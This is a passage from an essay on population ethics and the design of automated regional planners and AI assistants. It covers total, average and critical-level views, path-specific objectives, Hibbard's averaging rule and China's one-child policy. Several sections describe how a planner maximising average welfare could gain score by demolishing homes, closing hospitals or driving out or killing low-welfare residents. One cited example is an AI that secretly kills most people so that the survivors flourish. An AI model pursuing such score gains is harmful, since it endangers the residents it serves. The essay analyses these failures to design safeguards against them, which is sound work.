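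Broome applies this to climate change, which will kill many people and also change how many are born. If the change in births is neutral in the greedy sense, it may cancel the badness of the deaths, and climate change might be neither good nor bad. Broome thinks this absurd and gives up the intuition, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* (2009), Rabinowicz defends incomparability and argues that greediness is acceptable. On Rabinowicz's account, two outcomes can be incomparable because it is permissible to prefer either one.

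That may be right about value, but it gives a planner little help when populations differ greatly in size. P and Q are incomparable if the neutral range runs from 20 to 60, because their ranking changes at 40, but P is better if the range runs from 0 to 30. So someone still has to choose the range for the planner, which is no easier than choosing a critical level. Kuruc and colleagues note that refusing every comparison between populations of different sizes would be worse still, since almost every policy changes how many people will ever live. We could not then say even that humanity's survival would be better than its extinction tomorrow.

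Broome considers two other ways to limit the problem. One is to discount future welfare, which would make distant descendants count for very little. But a discount rate of 1 percent a year reduces the value of welfare thirty years away by only about a quarter, so it would not resolve a dispute about a plan for 2056. Broome also thinks discounting is arbitrary, since it would make Julius Caesar's wars worse than the Second World War.

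Neutrality could instead be a claim about our duties. A couple might do nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child, even if having one would make the world better. Likewise, a government could say that it has no duty to increase the population. This is a plausible limit on its duties, but a planner would still not know whether P or Q has the better outcome.

### When plans change who is born

Economists often try to avoid weighing one person's welfare against another's by looking for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, show why this method fails when the number of births can vary. Suppose two people could each consume one unit of a good, or only one of them could be born and consume both units. To tell whether either outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, we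 would have to know whether the second person is better or worse off unborn than alive with one unit.

Golosov and colleagues define two substitutes. A-efficiency compares only people who are alive in both outcomes. By this test, Q improves on P, because the million people who exist either way have 62 instead of 60.5. P-efficiency (for "populations", with no connection to plan P) also assigns a level of welfare to unborn people. If any life counts as better than never existing, moving from P to Q harms the 100,000 who are never born and moving from Q to P harms the million, so neither plan improves on the other.

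Both tests have serious defects. Under the second, if life always counts as better than never existing, no population can be too large, because choosing a smaller one always harms the people left out. The first can rank plans in a circle, as an example from Kuruc and colleagues shows (names added here).

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 10 | 10 | Not born |
| Second outcome | 9 | Not born | 9 |
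| Third outcome | Not born | 11 | 0 |

Only Ann exists in both the first and second outcomes, and she does better in the first. Only Cara exists in both the second and third, and she does better in the second. Only Ben exists in both the third and first, and he does better in the third. If a planner compared the outcomes two at a time, counting only the people who exist in both, it would rank each outcome below one of the others, and its choice would depend on where it stopped comparing.

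Even without a circle, these tests can approve several family sizes. In an example from Golosov and colleagues, a parent has 100 units to spend, and each child costs 24 to raise. The parent's welfare is the sum of the square roots of each family member's consumption. With two children, each person consumes about 17.3 units and the parent's welfare is about 12.5. With one child, each consumes 38 units and the parent's welfare is 12.3. The parent would prefer two children, but the first child would be worse off. Having the second child while keeping the first at 38 units would reduce the parent's welfare to about 11.5. Switching from either family size to the other would therefore make the parent or the first child, the two people who exist in both cases, worse off.

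Golosov and colleagues intend their tests to show whether families' own decisions waste opportunities to make people better off, not to choose a single best outcome. Crowding that only raises the price of land is not a waste in their sense, but pollution that parents ignore can be. A planner choosing between P and Q still has to decide how to weigh the 100,000.

### Ranking the plans under several views

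Each view the planner could apply throughout has consequences that many people reject. In an example from *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022), the total view ranks 101 people with a welfare of 1 above 10 people with a welfare of 10. Philosophers call the general version the repugnant conclusion, that for any number of excellent lives, a large enough number of barely good lives would be better.

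The average view avoids that problem but has another: it can favour adding a person who suffers over adding people whose lives are worth living. Suppose there are 10 people, each with a welfare of 10. Adding one person who suffers, at −1, lowers the average to 9, while adding 100 people whose lives are just worth living, at 1, lowers it to about 1.8. A critical-level view can give a similar result. If the critical level is 40, adding one life at −1 counts as a loss of 41, while adding five decent lives at 30 counts as a loss of 50.

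Sakamoto shows that a formula can avoid both problems and still satisfy several standard conditions. But under it, adding one person whose welfare is exactly 0 to a happy population can make the outcome worse, however much everyone else gains. Other researchers have stopped treating the repugnant conclusion as a decisive objection, partly because some version of it seems to follow from every serious candidate. The dispute is unlikely to end before the region has to choose a plan.

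Kuruc and colleagues therefore recommend testing a policy under a range of views. Their general formula can also give more weight to badly off people. Leaving that aside, a simple version scores a plan with $N$ people and average welfare $A$ as

$$N^{\theta}(A-c)$$

Here $c$ is the critical level and $\theta$ sets how much numbers matter. If $\theta$ is 0, the formula ranks plans by their average. If $\theta$ is 1 it gives the critical-level view, or the total view when $c$ is also 0. Values in between represent views on which each added person matters less as the population grows. For P and Q, the ranking changes at these points:

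| Critical level $c$ | P is better if $\theta$ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 1.00 |

At critical levels above 40, Q is better at every $\theta$ from 0 to 1.

These turning points are more useful to someone reading the plan than a single score. The planner might report that P is better if adding a life at 40 would be an improvement, and then describe such a life, which here would be two-thirds as good as the average life under P. People who can't choose a precise critical level may still be sure that theirs is well above or below 40.

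The turning point also depends on the forecast. Suppose the million others still have a welfare of 60.5 under P. If the extra 100,000 people had a welfare of 50 instead of 55, the turning point would fall from 40 to 35. If there were only 50,000 extra people, at 55, it would fall to 25. The planner should show this range too, because for someone with a critical level of 30, the choice depends on whether the subsidy would lead to 100,000 births or only 50,000.

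The average view also requires deciding whom to include. Suppose 9 million people outside the region have an average welfare of 20 and neither plan affects them. Averaged over everyone, welfare is 24.2 under Q and about 24.4 under P, so the average view now favours P. No one's welfare has changed, but the extra 100,000 people, with 55 each, are far above the wider average. This problem arises whenever $\theta$ is below 1. When $\theta$ is 1, people whom neither plan affects add the same amount to both scores, so including them does not change the ranking.

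Some economists would base the critical level on parents' own choices. Golosov and colleagues suggest setting it so that the family size parents prefer ranks best. Piacquadio (2022), in *Intergenerational Population Ethics*, derives a way to balance the size of generations against their welfare by respecting parents' preferences about fertility. This avoids imposing an outsider's critical level on families. But parents may not consider how their children will affect other people, and their preferences don't establish the value of a stranger's child in another country.

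### How often the views agree

The differences between the main views matter less when they recommend the same plan, and Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears think they often do. In their 2022 review, they argue that real policies rarely resemble the philosophers' examples, in which one person is added and nobody else is affected. They do not claim that the views always agree, and they advise researchers to test for agreement in each case.

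Their main example is a world whose population is shrinking while life improves. Let the population fall at a rate $d$ each year and welfare per person grow at a rate $g$, with $d$ larger than $g$ and both starting at 1. If we treat each year's residents as separate people for simplicity, then over the whole future

$$\text{total} = \frac{1}{d-g}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{d}{d-g}$$

With $d$ at 3 percent and $g$ at 1 percent, the total is 50 and the average is 1.5. If the population shrinks by 2 percent a year instead, the total rises to 100 and the average to 2. The slower decline is better on the total view because more people live, and on the average view because a larger share of them live in later, better times.

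In this example, the two views agree only if growth stays above about 0.67 percent. If the slower decline also cut growth from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, the total would still rise, to about 71, but the average would fall to about 1.43. The faster decline would also rank higher under a critical level of more than three times today's welfare, even if growth stayed at 1 percent.

The comparison also depends on the time horizon. Average welfare rises because later generations are better off and now make up a larger share of everyone who ever lives. A planner that compared average welfare in 2056 alone would find no such benefit.

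Kuruc and colleagues argue that a larger population is more likely to speed up growth than to slow it, because more people produce more ideas. Eden and Kuruc (2023) write that when there are more people, each has less of the natural resources in fixed supply, but any number of people can use the same invention.

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) adds the effects of ideas and age structure to the climate-economy model DICE. It compares a shrinking world population with one that eventually stabilises because fertility immediately rises to replacement level in every country where it is lower. By 2200 the two paths differ by billions of people, but temperatures differ by less than 0.1°C, because births take decades to change the population much and by then emissions per person are far lower. In a simplified calculation, stabilising the population adds about five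 years' worth of today's emissions to a long-run total of about a hundred years' worth.

An earlier version, *A Quantitative Assessment of the Climate Benefits and Economic Costs* (Kuruc, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), estimated that living standards would be 9.7 percent higher by 2150 with the stable population, and 26.7 percent higher by 2200. On these estimates the average and total views would agree in the long run. But both versions leave out some environmental costs, such as damage to biodiversity. The 2025 version also finds that the larger population has lower output per person in the coming decades, because children need support before they start work.

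Budolfson and colleagues assume, based on estimates from past research, that more people produce more ideas. With their values, 10 percent more workers eventually raise productivity by about 3 percent. In a simple model of production, this gain outweighs the loss from spreading fixed resources among more workers, as long as those resources account for less than about a third of income. The link between people and ideas would weaken if research came to depend less on the number of people.

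It is also much weaker for a region than for the world. The region's 100,000 extra residents would be about 0.001 percent of humanity, and everyone would share their inventions, while only the region's residents would share its river and land. Larger towns may bring some local benefits, such as more varied jobs, but a regional planner has less reason than a world planner to expect the average and total views to agree.

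Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, report an unexpected effect of exhaustible resources. A planner closer to the total view may want fewer people today than one closer to the average view, if it discounts the future only a little. This is probably because fewer people now would leave more of the resource for people later. Kuruc and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the choice of view makes little difference. That reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes a numerical example for climate change in which the result matters for both the direction and the size of the best population policy.

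Whether the total and average views both favour having fewer animals on factory farms depends on a judgement about how well the animals live. If their lives are worse than nothing, having fewer of them raises both total and average welfare across species. If their lives are slightly good but worse than the average, having fewer of them lowers the total and raises the average.

Even when the views favour the same kind of policy, they may disagree about how much of it to adopt. Suppose the region can choose among three levels of childcare subsidy.

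| Subsidy | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 60 | 60 million |
| Small | 1,030,000 | 61 | 62.8 million |
| Large | 1,100,000 | 60.5 | 66.6 million |

On both the total and average views, either subsidy is better than none. But the small subsidy is better on the average view and the large one is better on the total view. On the critical-level view, the better choice changes at a critical level of about 53. A planner that reported only the agreement on having a subsidy would leave out the disagreement about how much the region should spend.

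## Building a planner that does not steer population size

An automated planner scores each option with a formula, called its objective, and picks the highest-scoring one. If births, deaths or moves raise the score, the planner will tend to choose plans that cause them. A designer who doesn't want software to decide how many people live in a region has four main choices.

| Design | Population in the predictions | Population in the objective |
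|---|---|---|
| Fixed forecast | Same under every option | Same under every option |
| No credit | Depends on the option | Stays at a default value |
| Stated welfare function | Depends on the option | Counts according to an explicit formula |
| Limits with referral | Depends on the option | People decide when the change is large |

Suppose the forecast for 2056 is 1.15 million people and a scheme for 60,000 building plots would add another 36,000. A planner with a fixed forecast does not predict the extra 36,000. A no-credit planner predicts them but scores the scheme as if they had not come. A planner with a welfare function assigns a value to their presence, and one with a limit of 10,000 sends the scheme to the council because 36,000 exceeds the limit.

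A fixed forecast is adequate for planning water pipes, but it offers less protection against steering population size than it seems to. If engineers train the planner on measured results, such as surveys of residents' welfare after each plan, those results depend on the real population, which a plan can change even though the forecast stays fixed. Training will then favour plans that happened to move unhappy people out, much as a forecaster can reduce its error by changing the town it forecasts.

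### Averages that reward removing people

Suppose 1,000,000 people live in the region with an average welfare of 62, and 50,000 of them have a welfare of 30. Without those 50,000, the other 950,000 would have 60.5 million units of welfare between them, or about 63.7 each. The average would be 1.7 higher, although nobody's life would have improved.

A planner that maximises this average can get the increase by demolishing cheap rented homes or by closing the hospital that the 50,000 depend on. The score is the same whether they move away or die. Once the average is 63.7, residents with a welfare of 63 lower it too, so a planner with enough power would keep removing people until only those with the highest welfare remained.

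*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) gives an extreme example, in which an AI instructed to make all people flourish secretly kills most of them until the few who remain all flourish. A council's planner is more likely to reduce the population through the housing list. Many ordinary targets, including test scores per pupil and waiting times at clinics, can also be met by reducing the number of people counted.

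### Deciding who is in the average

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first posted in 2014, deals with this problem for a very powerful AI. The AI would learn a model of each living person, have each modelled person rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and choose actions that lead to a high average rating:

$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive when the AI makes its decision, $|D|$ is the number of people in it, and $u_d$ is person $d$'s rating. Hibbard leaves out future people because the AI could otherwise raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. The ratings come from people as they are now because the AI might otherwise alter their brains so that they rated everything highly.

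The AI needs a separate rule for people who die. Suppose four people rate a future at 0.9 and a fifth rates it at 0.2, for an average of 0.76. If the AI drops anyone it predicts will die from the average, an action that kills the fifth person raises the average to 0.9. Hibbard keeps the dead in the average with a score of zero, so the same death lowers it to 0.72.

Hibbard also considers removing people from the set only after they have died, just before the AI's next decision. This would not reward killing, because everyone alive would still be in the set when the AI scored its actions. But the objective would then change between decisions in a way that doesn't fit with maximising expected utility, so Hibbard prefers the zero.

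Maximising the lowest rating, in the spirit of John Rawls, makes the problem harder. If the person with the lowest rating will die whatever the AI does, scoring that person as zero means that nothing the AI does can improve the result. Leaving the dead out of the calculation can make it worthwhile for the AI to cause the death of the person with the lowest rating. Hibbard instead keeps the average but gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings.

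The region's planner could use a fixed list too. If it divides by the original 1,000,000 residents and counts the missing 50,000 as zero, the average falls from 62 to 60.5, so removing them no longer raises it. But zero is wrong for people who have only moved. If they would have a welfare of 35 in the next county, the planner should count 35. The average then rises to 62.25, only because the people who moved are better off.

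The list leaves out anyone not yet born, including the pupils of 2056, so a new school for them would have value only to the extent that people alive today care about future children. Hibbard accepts that the AI must update its objective as humanity changes and suggests that the current members of $D$ decide by consensus whom to add.

### When a planner has a reason to control population

Everitt and colleagues give a general test in *Agent Incentives* (2021). An AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to a higher score. To find out whether such an incentive is possible, the designer checks a causal diagram for a path of arrows from the AI's decision to its score that passes through the variable. For a decision $A$, a population $N$ and a score $U$, the path is

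$$A \rightarrow N \rightarrow U$$

Their example is a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click. Its recommendations influence users' opinions, which influence clicks, so the system may select articles to change those opinions.

A planner can steer population size even if its objective doesn't mention population. Suppose its score is the average wait at a clinic. New homes affect the number of patients, which affects the wait. Designers can't break either link in the real world, but they can change how the planner scores its actions.

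Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe an objective that gives a planner no credit for effects that pass through a chosen variable. They intend it for "delicate" variables, where it is hard to say what we want and easy to do harm on purpose. Population size seems to be one. They explain that a variable can be hard to score, for example, because its values have no agreed ranking or because the decision belongs to someone else, as when a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences. A housing department that leaves population policy to parliament is in a similar position.

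For population, the method works like this:

1. Choose a default action and predict the population that would follow from it.
2. Take a candidate plan and predict its effects on everything else, with the population kept on the default path.
3. Calculate the score from that prediction.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, using the same default population, and carry out the plan with the highest score.
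5. At the next decision, start again from the population that actually exists.

If $\bar a$ is the default action and $N_a$ is the population that would follow from action $a$, an ordinary planner chooses the action with the highest expected value of $U(a, N_a)$. A path-specific planner uses $U(a, N_{\bar a})$ instead.

An ordinary planner that maximises average welfare scores the plan to demolish the cheap rented homes at 63.7, because the 50,000 tenants leave the region and drop out of the average. A path-specific planner scores the plan as if they were still in the region without their homes. If their welfare would then be 20, the average is 61.5, and the planner ranks leaving the homes standing above demolishing them.

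The default has to specify who lives in the region as well as how many. If the default fixes only the total, at 1,000,000, the planner can still raise average welfare to 64 by replacing the 50,000 with newcomers who have a welfare of 70.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulated world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10. A person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as fixed, takes the long route.

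They also gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short route because the way was clear. The agent responded to the change but had no reason to cause it, and a planner should treat an unexpected rise in population in roughly the same way.

The other test used simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and users who got good recommendations came back more often. Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. The drift did not stop, but preferences drifted somewhat even when a system recommended articles at random.

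The researchers protected users' preferences but not the mix of users, because they considered it fair for a system to win loyalty by giving good service. The mix changed about as fast as before. For a city planner, the mix of users corresponds to the population, so a planner designed to leave residents' opinions alone could still fill the city with people who are easy to satisfy.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. On this definition, a path-specific planner may change the population but does not intend to. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the redesign of incentives to several agents, which would matter if neighbouring councils competed for residents.

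*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a different training method. The AI maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the action, and the paper proves that it has no control incentive over later states. A planner trained this way would gain nothing from a smaller population in ten years. But the overseer has to judge the long-term effects, and an overseer who approved whatever raised the forecast average would again reward the planner for removing people.

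A causal diagram doesn't prove that a real system behaves as intended. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it takes the diagram as given, and argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. An instruction to ignore population may likewise have no effect on a planner's choices. To check, an engineer could give the planner two versions of a problem that differ only in whether one plan drives out the 50,000 people. If the planner prefers that plan only when they leave, it is still steering population size.

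### Services for the wrong number of people

A path-specific planner that scores the plots using a population of 1.15 million may also plan schools and pipes for that number, although 1.186 million people will need them. The shortage will become apparent when the planner next makes a plan, but the pipes may already be laid by then.

The designer can split the planning into two steps. The planner first chooses the housing scheme using the default population, then sizes the services using a forecast for the chosen scheme. This works if the services don't affect how many people come. If a shortage of school places keeps families away, the planner can save money in the second step by building too few places, which again steers population size.

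If the planner leaves out the cost of schools for newcomers, the scheme looks cheaper than it is. If it includes the schools but not the newcomers' taxes or the benefit to them of living there, its calculations will favour plans that keep them out. The council should therefore check separately whether it can afford the scheme with the population it actually expects.

The method also relies on a prediction that nobody can check directly, because no one will observe the region with the scheme's homes and the default's population. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't establish these effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

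### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default.

| Default | In the recommendation test | For a region's population |
|---|---|---|
| What a trusted policy would lead to | Preferences after random recommendations | Forecast under current laws and plans |
| A rule for natural change | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly | Recent trends in births, deaths and migration |
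| The present value | Preferences at the start | Today's population |

All three defaults worked about equally well in the test, with the trusted policy slightly ahead. The choice of default matters far more over thirty years. Today's population would be a poor default for 2056 because the planner would build for today's mix of ages.

The choice between reasonable defaults can decide which plan ranks first. Suppose the council can afford either schools, worth 6 units to each child, or clinics, worth 1 unit to each resident. If the default has no childcare subsidy and leads to 150,000 children among 1,000,000 people, clinics rank first because they provide 1 million units and schools provide 900,000. If the default includes the subsidy and leads to 250,000 children among 1,100,000 people, schools rank first with 1.5 million units to the clinics' 1.1 million. Whoever sets the default needs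 to publish and justify it.

The default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the planner is considering, or the planner will again have an incentive to steer population size. But the default must reflect what has already happened, and this lets small changes add up. If each five-year plan drives away 2 percent of residents as a side effect, six plans reduce a population of 1,000,000 to about 886,000. Each new plan starts from the smaller population, so someone should keep the original forecast and compare the population with it, even after the planner has stopped using it.

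### Deaths should not count as side effects

A planner with a path-specific objective has no reason to change the population, but it also has no reason to avoid changing it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require what they call stability, which means that unintended effects on the variable, here population size, must be unlikely to do harm. They say that proving stability is an unsolved problem and that, in practice, stability is a matter of degree.

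Deaths clearly fail this condition. Suppose a new road would give each of 1,000,000 residents 0.01 units of welfare, or 10,000 units in all, and its pollution would cause 500 early deaths, each a loss of 25 units. The deaths outweigh the benefit by 2,500 units. But a planner that keeps the population at its default would build the road, because it scores the road as if those 500 people were still alive. It would also give a clinic no credit for saving lives.

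Moves can also fail the condition, since some people move because they have lost their homes. Births are harder to judge. Someone who thinks adding a person is neutral may see a small change in births as harmless, but on the total view any missing good lives are a loss.

Side effects can also push steadily in one direction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that optimising an objective can systematically influence something even when the AI has no control incentive over it. For example, if one-bedroom flats are the cheapest homes to build, a planner that minimises cost will build many of them, and couples in the region may have fewer children.

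A designer could count deaths while leaving out changes in births. The planner would add up the lifetime welfare of everyone alive now, including what they lose by dying early, and then add the welfare of the children expected under the default:

$$V(a) = \sum_{i \in D} w_i(a) + \sum_k B_k\, v_k(a)$$

Here $w_i(a)$ is the lifetime welfare of living person $i$ under plan $a$, $B_k$ is the number of births expected in social group $k$ under the default, and $v_k(a)$ is the average lifetime welfare of that group's children under the plan. The 500 deaths now count as a loss of 12,500 units, and 100,000 additional births add nothing. Each group has its own average because, with a single average for all children, the planner could raise its score by discouraging births among the poor.

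This can work, but births and deaths are not fully separable. Indonesia's family planning programme prevented some maternal deaths by reducing the number of births. If the planner holds births at their default when it evaluates the programme, it will not count those women's lives as a benefit, though the women were alive when the programme began. The designer could have the planner count effects on mothers that result from changes in births, but the planner would then have some reason to reduce births.

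The formula also treats similar children differently. If a child would be born under the default, the planner counts an increase in the child's lifetime welfare from 30 to 50. If the child would be born only because of the subsidy, the planner gives the same increase no weight until the child is born and the planner updates its list. By then it may have decided how many schools to build. The designer avoids a general theory of population only by deciding whose welfare counts. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of delicate variables a complicated ethical decision.

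### Giving the planner a formula or a target

A designer can instead give the planner a welfare function and let it steer population size openly. The direction depends heavily on the function. If 1,000,000 residents have an average welfare of 62, a planner that maximises total welfare would accept any average above about 56.4 in return for 100,000 more people. A planner with a critical level of 40 would require an average above 60. People can see these numbers and object to them, which they can't do when the judgement is hidden in a forecast.

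The designer can't avoid objections by waiting for a better formula for comparing populations. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* cites a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no population axiology can meet all of a certain set of ethical requirements at once.

A target population is simpler than a welfare function but harder to justify, because it sets the number of people without specifying how well they should live. China's one-child policy of 1980 is the best-known case in which mathematical models supported such a target. Song Jian, a missile scientist, analysed the country's population using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) reports that Song and Li Guangyuan presented computer projections of six possible futures at a conference in Chengdu in 1979, and that their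 figures overwhelmed the more cautious arguments of social scientists.

*Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age* (Wang, Dessalles and Chou, 2022) describes the mathematics Song used. Song took a standard equation for a population in which people grow older, and die and have children at rates that depend on their age. The equation is a continuous version of the arithmetic behind any population projection. Song treated the number of children per woman as the control, looked for a value that would keep the population at roughly 700 million to 1 billion within a century, and arrived at one child.

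The equation could show how to reach that range, but not that the range was right or that reaching it justified forcing women to have abortions. It also didn't show that a one-child limit was the only way to get there. Wang, Dessalles and Chou calculate from 1981 data that a minimum gap of about 39 months between births would eventually have made the population shrink if everyone had complied. China's existing "later, longer, fewer" campaign already required gaps of at least three or four years, depending on the account, and enforced its rules harshly.

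Song's most alarming figure was 4.3 billion people by 2080. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, note that this figure was based on three children per woman for a hundred years, an assumption they call implausible. Fertility had already fallen from around six children per woman in 1970 to less than three in 1978.

Historians disagree about how much Song mattered. Susan Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) calls Song the scientific architect of the strict policy, who persuaded China's leaders that it was the only way out. But the Library of Congress (2013) traces the idea of one child per couple to a 1973 government campaign with the slogan "one is not few". According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979 with Deng Xiaoping's support, and Song's warning came the following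 year. The dates partly conflict, since Guo and colleagues place the Chengdu presentation in 1979. The evidence best fits the view that China's leaders already favoured the idea, were unsure how strict to be, and took Song's figures as a reason to be very strict.

Researchers also dispute the policy's effect. *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy* (2015) finds that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy began, and attributes most of the later fall to economic development. Guo and colleagues give more weight to enforcement, especially after 1991, when local officials' careers came to depend on meeting population targets. The government has claimed that birth control prevented 400 million births by 2005. Wang, Cai and colleagues show how much such figures depend on what one assumes would have happened instead. The demographer Daniel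 Goodkind calculates a total for 2005 of 257 million if China would otherwise have followed Vietnam's path, and 381 million if it would have followed the average of 16 other countries.

China's government now wants more births. It allowed three children per couple in 2021 and, after annual births fell below 10 million, introduced childcare subsidies in 2025. An automated planner that still used Song's target would reject those subsidies, because China's population of about 1.4 billion is above that target. Anyone who gives a planner a population target should also decide who can change it and how often they must review it.

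### Limits that send decisions to people

A designer can let the planner act alone when a plan has a small effect on population size, and have it send the options to the council when the effect is larger. The threshold might be a change in births and moves equal to 1 percent of the population, or 10,000 people. The planner's objective would still count every death.

A fixed percentage misses some important cases. When plans P and Q were almost equal in welfare per person, 1,667 extra people were enough to reverse their ranking on the total view. A planner with a limit of 10,000 people would not refer that choice. The planner should also refer any choice in which the population effect could reverse the ranking on a view that the council takes seriously.

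The planner also needs to count people in a way it can't get around. Five schemes that each add 8,000 people are each under the limit but add 40,000 together, so the limit should apply to the running total. It should also apply separately to arrivals and departures, because a scheme that drives out 20,000 poor residents and attracts 20,000 rich ones leaves the total unchanged.

If the planner makes its own population forecasts, errors will tend to weaken the limit. Among a hundred schemes, some of those forecast to fall just below 10,000 will have larger effects than the planner predicted, and it can choose these without referring them. A separate model or team should make the forecasts for any scheme near the limit.

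Refusing to act can also change the population. If the planner puts a new hospital on hold while the council considers it, people may die who would have lived. The council should set a deadline for each referral and decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes. For a hospital, the safer choice may be to start building while the council decides.

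## What an AI assistant can do when its instructions say nothing about population size

An engineer can set a dedicated planner's objective in advance, but a general-purpose AI assistant usually has to work out its objective from a sentence or two that a user types. If an official asks for a 30-year regional plan that will "make residents better off", the request doesn't specify which residents, at what date, or whether to add up their welfare or average it.

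### What the request leaves open

Suppose the region has 1,000,000 residents and the assistant drafts two plans, called Renewal and Growth. Renewal would repair roads and clinics. Growth would open 60,000 building plots and subsidise childcare, using loans that the next generation must repay. The table gives invented figures for average lifetime welfare.

| Group | People | Renewal | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
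| Today's residents | 1,000,000 | 60 | 61 |
| Children expected under either plan | 300,000 | 65 | 60 |
| People who move in only under Growth | 36,000 | 45 (elsewhere) | 50 |
| Children born only under Growth | 40,000 | Not born | 50 |

The better plan depends on how the assistant reads the request.

| Reading of "make residents better off" | Renewal | Growth | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for today's residents | 60 | 61 | Growth |
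| Average for today's residents and the children expected under either plan | 61.2 | 60.8 | Renewal |
| Average for everyone who lives in the region | 61.2 | 60.2 | Renewal |
| Total for everyone who lives in the region | 79.5 million | 82.8 million | Growth |

Because of the loan, the comparison also depends on when residents are surveyed. They would probably be better off under Growth in 2036, but might be better off under Renewal in 2056, when the region would be repaying its debt.

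The official may not realise that anything is missing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when a request has several reasonable interpretations. The official might not define "residents", for example, because the meaning seems obvious, but the word becomes ambiguous when a plan changes who lives in the region.

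Vague wording can be harder for an assistant to handle than a missing detail. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from clearly specified office and programming tasks in different ways. Agents that read a phrase like "the file" often confidently guessed the wrong file. Deleting the phrase sometimes made the gap easier to notice. An instruction that uses the phrase "better off" is vague in much the same way.

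### Whether the assistant can stay neutral

Copying the government statisticians' official forecast can decide which plan ranks higher, even though the choice looks neutral and the statisticians never meant their forecast to do this. If the assistant uses one population for both Renewal and Growth, it leaves out the 76,000 people who would live in the region only under Growth. It then compares the plans for the other 1.3 million people, and Renewal scores higher, by 79.5 million to 79.0 million.

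When plans lead to different population sizes, the assistant can't recommend one and remain neutral about population size, because even ignoring the extra births gives them a weight of zero. It can avoid taking a side by reporting that Renewal is better if the births count for nothing and Growth is better if they count in full. This still isn't completely neutral, because the assistant also chooses which plans to draft. If it never proposed a childcare subsidy, the official would have no extra births to consider.

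The assistant can also use someone else's answer. The user may have said that the plan is for current residents and their children, a law may require the region to consider its neighbours, or the council that commissioned the plan may have a published policy on growth. In each case the assistant can rank the plans without a view of its own. But the user, the law and the council may all leave open whether an additional child is a benefit. England's housing formula, for example, gives councils a number of homes to plan for without settling that question.

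An assistant that defers to the council avoids imposing its own view of population size, but it is still deciding who may speak for the newcomers and for children not yet born. This decision is usually easy for a council's own plan, because elected councillors have the authority to make the plan and voters can remove them. It is much harder when a property developer asks for the plan.

### What developers have published about contested values

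OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both companies' documents broadly support deferring. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also expects a model working as an agent to fill in some missing details itself, while carefully controlling side effects.

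OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover something and remain faithful to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". A model that quietly chose between Renewal and Growth based on its own population ethics would fit that description.

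Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new version of the manual. A model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a plan has to favour growth because the council leader is known for favouring it.

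Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its model, Claude, than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* explains that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of "correct" ones. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them, and also to care about humanity as a whole. Lawfare, a law and security publication, describes these ethics as Western and centred on the individual's privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. Such values fit more easily with concern for existing people than with a judgement about people who might be born.

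These principles favour showing the official the choice, but they don't specify how a model should weigh 40,000 births against a loss to other children. Models also don't always follow the principles. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

### The moral leanings of language models

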